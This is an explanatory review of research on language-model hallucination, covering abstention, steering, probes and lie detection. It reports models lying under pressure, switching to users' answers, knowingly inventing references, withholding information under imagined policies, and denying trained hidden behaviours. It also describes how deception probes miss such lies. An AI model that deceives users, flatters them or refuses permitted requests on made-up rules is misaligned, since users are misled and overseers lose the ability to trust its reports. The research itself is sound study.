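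Abstaining on nine questions in ten was not well judged. At a threshold of 0.5, one version of OLMo 3, an open model, abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly. The models had apparently responded to the wording of the prompt and not to their chance of answering each question correctly.

The models may have had no usable estimate of those chances, so Moon gave them one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the rule. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. This scale understates partial compliance, because a model that follows the threshold only gradually also scores well below 1, but 0.037 is still very low. The models did somewhat better, averaging 0.182, when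 the prompt contained only probabilities and a rule, with no question or answer. Some of them seem able to apply the rule in the abstract but not to their own answers.

However, the information was partly available in the models' output. Moon took each model's P(True) for its own answer, adjusted it to match how often such answers were right, and used the threshold to decide for the model whether to answer. At a threshold of 0.5, this method led to answers on 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. When the models decided for themselves whether to say "I abstain", they answered 7%, with 82% accuracy. Under the scoring rule, Moon's method gained 0.092 points per question over never answering, and the models' own decisions gained 0.025.

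This is the closest parallel to the logic experiment, since the models' probabilities supported better decisions than the models made. It has a similar weakness, because the adjustment used labeled answers from the same set of questions, and a fixed cut-off works less well on questions unlike those used to set it. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the policy did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than never answering.

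Larger models do not clearly solve the problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with prompts that stated the penalty for an error and asked for an answer and a confidence level. According to Moon, the models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose, although applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved the scores. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident. A general habit of guessing does not explain why GPT-4o was too cautious under such a lenient rule.

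### Training on the penalty

Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with what benchmarks encourage developers to train, so prompts are an incomplete test of their argument. A fairer test changes the reward during training, which has so far worked most clearly with a single, fixed penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) first examines 11 frontier models whose prompts stated penalties of up to 100 points for an error, then trains models with such penalties. Moon reports that stated penalties only partly changed abstention, but that models each trained for one penalty did better than a threshold applied from outside when the penalty was high. So the incentive does matter when it is used in training and not just stated in the prompt.

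Training one model to follow any threshold a user requests has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that put a random threshold in each training prompt. The attempt failed, and the researchers who made it blamed the noise from mixing so many thresholds. Others have argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every level of risk.

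Moon had a similar problem with OLMo 3. After fine-tuning on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds mostly corrected the order. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did better with the simpler training. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not in its training, it scored higher than it would have by never answering, while the original model scored lower.

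The new behaviour was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, an instruction unrelated to confidence or scoring, raised the share of questions that the first OLMo model answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. Moon also found that OLMo learned to choose which questions to answer about as well from labels based on another model's performance as from labels based on its own, and concluded that it had learned which questions are generally hard, not which ones it could answer itself. Qwen did slightly better with labels based on its own performance.

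## Whether models use the signal when they answer

The experiments with OLMo suggest that training can change how often a model abstains without making it use its own estimate of whether it is right. Ordinary models may also not use the information that a probe finds, just as the needle on a car's fuel gauge predicts how far the car will go, but moving the needle by hand does not change the distance.

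To find out whether a signal affects the answer, researchers change the signal and see whether the output changes. The usual method, called steering, adds a direction *d* to a hidden state *h* while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* *d*

The number *α* sets the size of the push. If the model uses the signal, pushing in opposite directions should have opposite effects. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a good experiment also tries pushes of the same size in random directions. Marks and Tegmark used steering to change how models labeled statements they were given. It is harder to change what a model asserts in its own words.

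### Pushing a model towards the truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B, using true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was 83% accurate. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, for each head, calculated the direction from its mean output on false answers to its mean output on true ones. As the model wrote, they shifted each selected head's output along that direction by 15 standard deviations.

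The table shows results for LLaMA and two versions of it trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Vicuna. The combined score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model scored only on truthfulness could get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment".

| Model | Combined score | Truthful answers | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
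| LLaMA 7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Judging by the figures for Vicuna, the intervention also reduced the share of informative answers from about 93% to 84%, and stronger interventions produced more replies of "I have no comment". Vicuna became worse at predicting ordinary web text too, with its perplexity rising from about 14 to 29. For LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt was simpler and worked better than the intervention alone. It gave a combined score of 49.5%, and adding the intervention raised this only to 51.4%.

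The push was the same for every question, so it contained no information about which answer was right. LLaMA must therefore have been able to produce many of the truthful answers already, but this does not show that it had recognised its usual answers as false. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so a general shift towards sceptical or cautious wording could also raise the score. The multiple-choice results fit that explanation, because the push hardly changed how often LLaMA gave a true option the highest probability, even though the answers it wrote itself became truthful much more often.

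Without readjustment, the same directions raised LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on TriviaQA and by four to five points on Natural Questions and MMLU. These gains were much smaller than on TruthfulQA, but the directions seem to affect more than answers about popular myths.

### How a familiar name can trigger an invented answer

Later steering experiments had clearer effects on whether a model answers at all. *Do I Know This Entity?* tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned set. Some features were active almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of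 the features for unknown subjects responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown subjects, and it declined to answer some. When they strengthened the unknown-subject feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and when they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-subject feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

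These features also affect recall. Some attention heads in Gemma's upper layers retrieve facts from a name's hidden states, and they normally attend more to known names. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made these heads attend less even to a known name.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's computation with 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. They used it to map which features activate or suppress others on a given prompt, then tested the map by changing features in Claude itself.

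When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no definite record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that the user-assistant conversation format seems to activate by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known subjects and known answers suppress the group, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

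This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-subject and known-answer features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

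Claude's default to decline applies to every question and contains no information about Karpathy's papers, so overriding it is different from overriding doubt about the answer. Claude's features registered that the name was familiar, but the experiment does not show that they also registered the attribution as false. The error resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. In the Batkin case, by contrast, a signal that the name is unfamiliar helps to stop Claude from guessing. Both cases concern whether the model recognises that it does not know the answer, and neither shows it recognising that a particular answer is false.

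The account is also incomplete. The pushes had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as examples, not as evidence of how often the mechanism operates.

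A false sense of familiarity cannot easily explain every invented answer, because models also answer questions about names they have never seen. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 3,000 questions about made-up subjects. One reply placed the star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius, and another placed Tedoso Hall in the United States.

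Models invented answers about made-up subjects, instead of declining, more often for some kinds of fact than for others. For each relation, such as the one between a landmark and its country, Lu and colleagues fitted a single linear map from the hidden state of the subject to that of the answer. The better this map worked on real subjects, the more often a model invented answers about made-up ones, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. They suggest that such a map makes it easy to produce a plausible country for any landmark, known or not, but they did not intervene to test this. A simpler explanation, which their controls do not fully rule out, is that guessing is easier when a question has few possible answers. The prompt also asked for "a single short phrase", which may have discouraged the models from declining. Moon found that a similar instruction could undo a model's training to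 abstain.

### Turning invented answers into refusals

Researchers may be able to detect when a model is about to invent an answer and make it decline instead. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei tested this with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions concern well-known facts, and others concern obscure ones that probably appeared in the models' training data. The rest mostly concern events after the training data ended. Without the obscure questions, a probe could predict errors just by detecting recent dates.

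Kazei mainly studied Qwen3 1.7B, which answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. A probe that read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the model would decline or answer wrongly with 89.4% accuracy. The best classifier that used only features of the question reached 82.0%. The probe's advantage was 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B. It was within the noise for Llama 3.2 3B on ConfabQA, but when the probe had to separate refusals from all other responses on PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's hidden states added 18 and 25 points.

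However, a model that is about to refuse has not necessarily recognized that it doesn't know the answer. Qwen refused 147 questions, all about recent events. It never refused an obscure question, even though it got two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals seem to depend mainly on cues that a question is too recent, but not on the date alone, because the probe still had a 9.6-point advantage when Kazei looked only at recent questions.

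Kazei then pushed the hidden state once along the probe's direction, just before the model generated its first token. The table shows the results for 30 responses of each original type. Push sizes are relative to the average length of the hidden state, and negative numbers mean pushes away from refusal.

| Original response | Result | −1.2 | No push | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
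| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | Becomes a refusal | 10% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Stays correct | 93% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

With a push of 0.9, nearly every wrong answer started like a refusal, usually with "As", the first word of Qwen's stock phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff". But fewer than a third became refusals. For example, Qwen had named Luis Llosa as the director of *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. After the push, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez instead.

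Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing its hidden states, turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, and forcing "No" turned 27%. With only 30 answers in each test, neither rate is clearly different from the push's 30%. The push therefore seems to do little more than choose the first word. Two other directions, found by different methods, had about the same effect even though the three were between 50 and 81 degrees apart, so successful steering does not show that researchers have found the one direction the model uses.

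The reverse push, which prevented Qwen's refusals, is a better test of hidden knowledge. It turned most of the refusals into wrong answers. If Qwen had been withholding right answers, the push should have revealed some of them. Pushing towards refusal also made about a third of the correct answers wrong.

Steering worked better on Gemma 2 2B. Pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in random directions. A push about six times the size of the hidden state turned 87% into refusals, but pushes that large can distort a model's output in other ways. Llama declined so many questions about recent events that only 12 wrong answers were left for the test, too few for a clear result.

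Kazei concludes that Qwen does the opposite of Gemma and Claude, attempting an answer by default and declining only when something triggers a refusal. Among 32,768 features from one late layer, Kazei found one that produces the opening of a refusal but none that marks an invented answer. The features captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so a signal that marks invented answers could still exist. But the simplest reading is that Qwen invents an answer the same way it recalls one, except that the fact is missing.

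### Steering towards correct answers

On ConfabQA, Qwen's hidden states added at most about three points to predictions of correctness, but that result does not hold for every model. On balanced samples of PopQA, the hidden states added 4.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3 4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. On TriviaQA, they added 9.6 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 21.3 for Llama.

Llama's advantage did not come mainly from predicting refusals. When Kazei excluded refusals, Llama's hidden states still added 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. Llama's probes also transferred well between datasets, while those for Qwen and Gemma did not. One possible cause is that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. If so, training can build or strengthen a model's internal signal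 that it doesn't know an answer. But the models differ in many other ways, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether that training was the cause.

The probe reads Llama's hidden state before the model has produced an answer, so even Llama's result does not show a model recognising a false answer. The features of the question also do not reliably show how famous its subject is, so some of Llama's advantage may come from recognising familiar names, the kind of signal that sceptics emphasise.

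Kazei also pushed Qwen along its correctness direction and found no clear effect. The strongest pushes towards and away from correctness each turned 17% of wrong answers into right ones. These changes were concentrated in a few questions that Qwen had narrowly missed, so almost any disturbance could have changed the answer. Kazei notes that this result is in tension with the gains Li and colleagues reported. The two experiments differ in several ways, however. For example, a model may well have both the myth and the truth available for a TruthfulQA question, but if it has not stored an obscure fact, there may be no right answer for a push to bring out. Qwen also had little correctness signal to push, so we can conclude little about Llama from this result.

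### Training models on an internal signal

Developers can also use a signal from a model's hidden states as a reward in training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, did this with Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained one probe to find factual claims in the model's long answers and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones that scored well.

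The labels for all these probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which used web search for most of them. Computing the rewards by reproducing those judgments from Gemma's hidden states cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything during training.

The method reduced hallucinations by 58% when combined with monitoring and a choice among 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from the corrections and retractions, and 35 came from inserting them into the text, which made Gemma more accurate in the rest of its answer. Hallucinations fell by roughly 30% without any training when the researchers gave the original model the same monitoring and inserted its corrections.

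The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10-point reduction was not due to excessive caution. But the monitoring missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of the hallucinations the monitoring caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the rest badly.

A model trained against a probe could learn to change its hidden states so that the probe stops flagging false claims, without making fewer of them. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. This makes the method safer, but it also means that the training did not directly teach the model to use the signal in its own hidden states.

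A second experiment used a similar reward for answers based on supplied documents. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained a small classifier on the strength of selected attention heads' outputs for true and false TruthfulQA answers. Its estimate of hallucination risk, *H*, became a penalty in the reward:

reward = *α* × (overlap with the reference answer) − *λ* × *H*

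Here *α* and *λ* set the weight of each part. The overlap alone does little to keep a model from giving the right year for the Eiffel Tower and then adding a rivet count that the documents do not mention. The share of answers with unsupported claims was lower than with the strongest rival system, by 10.7 percentage points for Qwen3 8B, 5.6 for Llama 3 8B and 3.3 for Llama 2 13B. An unsupported claim can still be true, so this share measures faithfulness to the documents, not truth.

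Developers can also train a model to act on its output probabilities. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, recorded the average log probability that each of six models gave its own answers. They then fine-tuned each model to keep its more confident answers and replace the others with "I'm not sure", without labels of right and wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but the model answered only 38% of the questions. If the original model had answered all of 1,000 questions, the training would remove about 380 wrong answers and 240 right ones.

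Training on correctness labels instead gave an error rate of 14.9%, and the researchers detected no significant difference between the two methods in any of the six models. Training the models to answer the doubtful questions more firmly did not help. So the models' uncertainty was useful for deciding when to abstain, but only where it was visible in their probabilities. The fine-tuning kept confident errors as correct examples. Refusal training similarly failed on the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied.

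Interventions give researchers more control over whether a model attempts an answer than over what it treats as true. One reason is that a model can refuse any question in the same way, but to answer correctly it needs a fact that it may not have. To show that a model knowingly states a falsehood, an experiment would have to find a signal that a particular answer is false before the model commits to that answer. It would also have to show that strengthening the signal makes the model reject the answer. The gains on TruthfulQA come closest to showing this, but much of the improvement could be explained by the model becoming more cautious in general.

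## Hallucinations compared with deliberate lies

If a model knows its hallucinations are false, they should resemble the false statements it makes on purpose. Researchers produce deliberate falsehoods by telling a model to lie, giving it a character who would say something false, or putting it under pressure, for example as the spokesperson of a company with something to hide. They then check whether the model gives the right answer when nothing in the prompt favors a wrong one.

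*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes lies from hallucinations by the prompt. A wrong answer is a lie if the model knows the right one and the prompt asks for a falsehood or rewards it, while wrong answers to ordinary factual questions are hallucinations. This definition is convenient for experiments, but it cannot show whether the two differ inside the model. If a model gives a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, as when Gemma answered "pentagon" for a solid with five faces, the error would count as a hallucination because the prompt neither asked for a falsehood nor rewarded one.

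### Contradicting a belief under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) look for lies by asking a model about the same fact with and without pressure. Each of the roughly 1,500 examples is built around a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Separately, the researchers ask about it neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, and they count a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief as a lie.

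*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some prompts concern widely documented facts or confidential facts given in the prompt. Others ask the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

This design separates honesty from accuracy. The table shows how MASK would classify four hypothetical pairs of answers about the poverty rate.

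| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | No |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| 8% | 8% | No | No |
| 8% | 11.4% | No | Yes |

A model that consistently answers 8% is inaccurate but honest, as many hallucinations would be. If a model's neutral answers vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Kalai's birthday, MASK records no belief and therefore no lie.

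Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none of the models whose results they show was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The most capable models answered accurately more than 70% of the time when asked neutrally, so they usually had the facts.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Part of that fall may come from the scoring, which counts a statement as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief. Larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so they had more opportunities to lie.

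GPT-4o often acknowledged its lies. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked about its previous statement, its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. However, the researchers built the intent to mislead into the prompts and did not test whether a model had that intent. Comparing a model's statements only with its beliefs would also catch errors it makes despite knowing the answer. Gemma's "pentagon", for example, contradicts its six neutral answers too. To tell a lie from a failure of recall, researchers need evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

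### Hidden states during lies and hallucinations

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared lies and hallucinations directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they computed one truth direction with a prompt to be honest and another with a prompt to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel at the layers where true and false statements first separated. They began to diverge in the middle layers and were almost opposite by the later layers. The model seems to encode which statements are true and then reverse that information to produce the requested answer.

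The pattern held for many wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model was instructed to always agree with the user, who then claimed that Beijing is a city in Serbia. Yang and colleagues report similar changes when the model played a salesman with an incentive to overstate a product's quality, although it was not told to lie.

Hallucinations looked different from deliberate lies. Yang and colleagues called a question known if the model got it right in at least eight of ten attempts, and unknown if it got it wrong at least that often. True and false separated clearly on known questions but less clearly on unknown ones, where the hidden states in later layers formed curves instead of two groups. On unknown questions, the model had no well-defined truth direction to reverse. The researchers suggest that its knowledge of these facts was unstable or incomplete.

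This is direct evidence that many hallucinations are not concealed lies, but the choice of questions limits it. A model that fails eight times out of ten probably lacks the answer, so we would expect weak separation. Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer are better candidates for lies, but the comparison leaves them out because they occur on questions the model usually gets right.

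The reversal is also not specific to lying. When the model described a scene from another person's viewpoint, Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal in the direction that separates left from right. It may occur whenever a model works out one answer and converts it into another.

Yang and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a few attention heads during lies and inserted those averages into honest runs. This shifted the model's answers and rotated the truth direction, while changing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation share a cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

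### Probes trained on deception

A probe trained on lies could test hallucinations for signs of lying, provided that the model represents instructed and unprompted lies similarly. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this in Llama 3.1 70B. Each system prompt contained a true fact and either an instruction about honesty or an incentive to deceive. The directions for instructed and unprompted deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up statements and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

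Probes trained on unprompted deception had a balanced accuracy of 98% on instructed deception. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly classified. Probes trained on instructed deception reached 89% on unprompted deception, compared with 93% for probes trained and tested on unprompted deception.

The unprompted lies were detectable only after the model had started to respond. At the last token of the prompt, a probe had a balanced accuracy of 53%, barely better than guessing. Since these lies had no clear early signal, the lack of one before a hallucination does not show that the model is sincere.

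*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports less encouraging results on transfer. Its detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But the AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.72 on unprompted deceptive responses, the kind of lie that most resembles a hallucination. Fewer than one in ten of the deceptive test responses were unprompted, so the overall score can be high even when the detector fails on them.

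Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe. They trained it on hidden states from a model that was told to be either honest or deceptive and then read factual statements. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) corrected how the code set the cut-off, and the share of lies caught in a role-play test fell from 96% to 73%.

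Cooney and colleagues then trained Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. The median balanced accuracy of probes built by the Goldowsky-Dill method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these denials. One of the models made up citations about AI safety, but the researchers tested the probe on the model's denials that it did this, not on the citations themselves, so this was not a test of hallucinations.

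*Position* (2026), a critique of research on AI deception, comes closer to testing honest mistakes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes often raised false alarms when a model was sarcastic, played a game of giving wrong answers, or translated someone else's lie. The tests also included characters who don't know the truth, such as a medieval peasant. The peasant's errors are not quite honest mistakes by the model, because the model is only playing someone ignorant. A probe that flags them may have detected that the model has the right answer.

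*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also reports that a general deception probe flagged harmless fiction. It suggests the probe may even treat a true statement as deceptive when the model's role, such as defending a company, requires lying.

The experiments by von Klinski and colleagues help explain such failures. The researchers defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly in that role. The table gives AUROCs for some of their probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In the second column, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. In the third, right and wrong answers both follow the persona's prompt. In the last, the right answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]".

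| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Right answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same kind of statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
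| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Truth probes can therefore respond to lies, but most of the probes in the table failed to distinguish truth from instruction-following. They scored "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)" because "[11]" followed the instruction. A hallucination usually does what the user asked, so such a probe could classify it as honest whether or not the model represented it as false.

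The probe in the last row, which von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves, avoids this problem because its training included cases where the instructions called for the wrong answer. Its success with the personas suggests that a model playing a conspiracy theorist still holds information about what is true. But the researchers discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so they did not test the probe on hallucinations.

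Even deliberate lies do not seem to share one signal that existing probes can find. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a linear probe on four kinds of lie by Mistral Small 24B. Its AUROC was 0.84 when the model lied about itself, for example about whether it was human, but 0.56 when the model denied knowing the user's gender. The AUROC was 0.31 when the model gave a wrong answer in a harmful context and 0.13 when it denied having dangerous knowledge, which means the probe mostly ranked those lies as more honest than honest answers.

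Probes trained on examples from each test, using the model's hidden states at a follow-up question, scored between 0.82 and 1.00. The hidden states therefore differed between lies and honest answers, but the difference varied with the type of lie. If a deception probe fails to flag a hallucination, that is weak evidence that the model was sincere.

### Giving in to the user

A model may also abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees. Ying and colleagues asked models science and maths questions, then repeated the questions with a user biography, which might mention a PhD in mathematics, and the answer the user favored. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying, and compared these cases with ones where the model kept its own answer.

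Ordinary truth probes mostly miss these switches, but probes trained on such cases separated them almost perfectly. Post-training accounts for part of the gap. Probes trained on four kinds of truth detected the switches with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the assistant version. Ying and colleagues suggest this change may help explain why assistants are more prone to agreeing with users.

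It is less clear that the model knew its new answer was false. A mathematician's disagreement is a good reason to reconsider, and Ren and colleagues excluded from MASK any prompts that might change a model's belief. The label also depends only on whether the model switched answers, so its original answer could have been the wrong one. This is clearer in Yang and colleagues' example about Beijing, because the user offered no evidence and the model's hidden states still separated true from false before the reversal. But in that experiment the model agreed because the prompt told it to.

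### Written reasoning that admits invention

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show more directly than a probe does that a model knows its answer is false. In the system card for o1, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI (2024) reports searching 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts for deception. GPT-4o read each response and the reasoning behind it, a method that had been 92% accurate on a small test set.

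GPT-4o flagged 180 responses (0.17%) as deceptive. In 91 of them, the model had imagined a policy against answering and withheld information because of it. Another 43 (0.04%) were "intentional hallucinations", in which the model made up information and its reasoning contained evidence that it knew it was doing so. OpenAI describes the reasons for flagging the other 46 as relatively harmless.

The intentional hallucinations mostly occurred when users wanted references that the model could not look up. In one case, the model listed references even though its reasoning suggested it knew it could not find any. OpenAI searched for the first one, a 2018 article on X-ray optics, and could not find it.

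In these cases, the model recognises that it has no source before it answers. Experiments on hidden states have struggled to show awareness this early. The model may not judge each title to be false, but it has little reason to think that a citation it knowingly made up is real.

Other cases are more ambiguous. In *why is o1 so deceptive*, an online discussion of these findings, one commenter examined a brownie recipe link that appeared to be invented. The baking website exists and has many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the link as real when the commenter asked about it. The model that produced the link may have made the same mistake. A participant in the discussion also objected to how OpenAI played down such cases, arguing that the model presumably knew the user wanted real references.

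In an earlier count, reported by Futurism, OpenAI flagged 0.8% of responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1, as deceptive. Just over 0.5% of responses included a hallucination, and two-thirds of those appeared intentional. Apparently intentional hallucinations therefore made up at least 0.33% of responses, roughly eight times the later rate, so neither count is a precise guide. The two-thirds figure also can't be applied to hallucinations in general, because OpenAI was looking for deception and would have missed most honest mistakes.

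OpenAI warns that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. One check is whether a belief that appears in the reasoning also affects what the model does elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues trained models to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. They then gave the models new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where word endings can depend on the speaker's gender. Models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the assumption 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those based on Qwen 3.5.

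This supports treating the reasoning as evidence of belief in those models. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on trained lies, another language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above any probe. But the comparison favored the model reading the reasoning, because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Language models seem to make things up knowingly much less often than they hallucinate by mistake, although the published rates are hard to compare. OpenAI reports that o1-preview hallucinated on 44% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA and 23% of the questions about people in PersonQA, but it uses both sets to elicit hallucinations. MASK's high lie rates likewise come from prompts designed to make models lie. If only 1% of the 102,443 responses to more ordinary prompts contained a hallucination, the 43 intentional ones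 would make up about 4% of those 1,024 responses. The true number of intentional hallucinations could be higher, because a model can knowingly make up a reference without writing that it is doing so, or answer without any written reasoning.

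## Whether hallucination counts as dishonesty

o1 gave a dishonest answer by most definitions when it listed references after writing in its reasoning that it could not find any. Most hallucinations come without such a statement. Whether they count as dishonest depends on what happens inside the model and on how dishonesty is defined, and researchers define it in several incompatible ways.

### Lying, honesty and bullshit

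Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards that AI systems' statements should meet, distinguish three properties. For every statement *S*, a system is

- **truthful** if it states *S* only when *S* is true,
- **honest** if it states *S* only when it believes *S*, and
- **undeluded** if it believes *S* only when *S* is true.

A system that states something false is dishonest, meaning it does not believe what it said, or deluded, meaning it believes something false. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago is honest but deluded if it believes this, and dishonest if it believes he was born in Honolulu.

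A model may also have no settled belief. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday and probably believed none of them. By Evans and colleagues' definition, an honest system states only what it believes, so these answers were dishonest. They were less clearly lies, if lying means asserting what one believes to be false. A confident guess at a birthday comes close to a lie because anyone guessing should expect to be wrong, but a guess at a yes-or-no question does not, because it has an even chance of being right.

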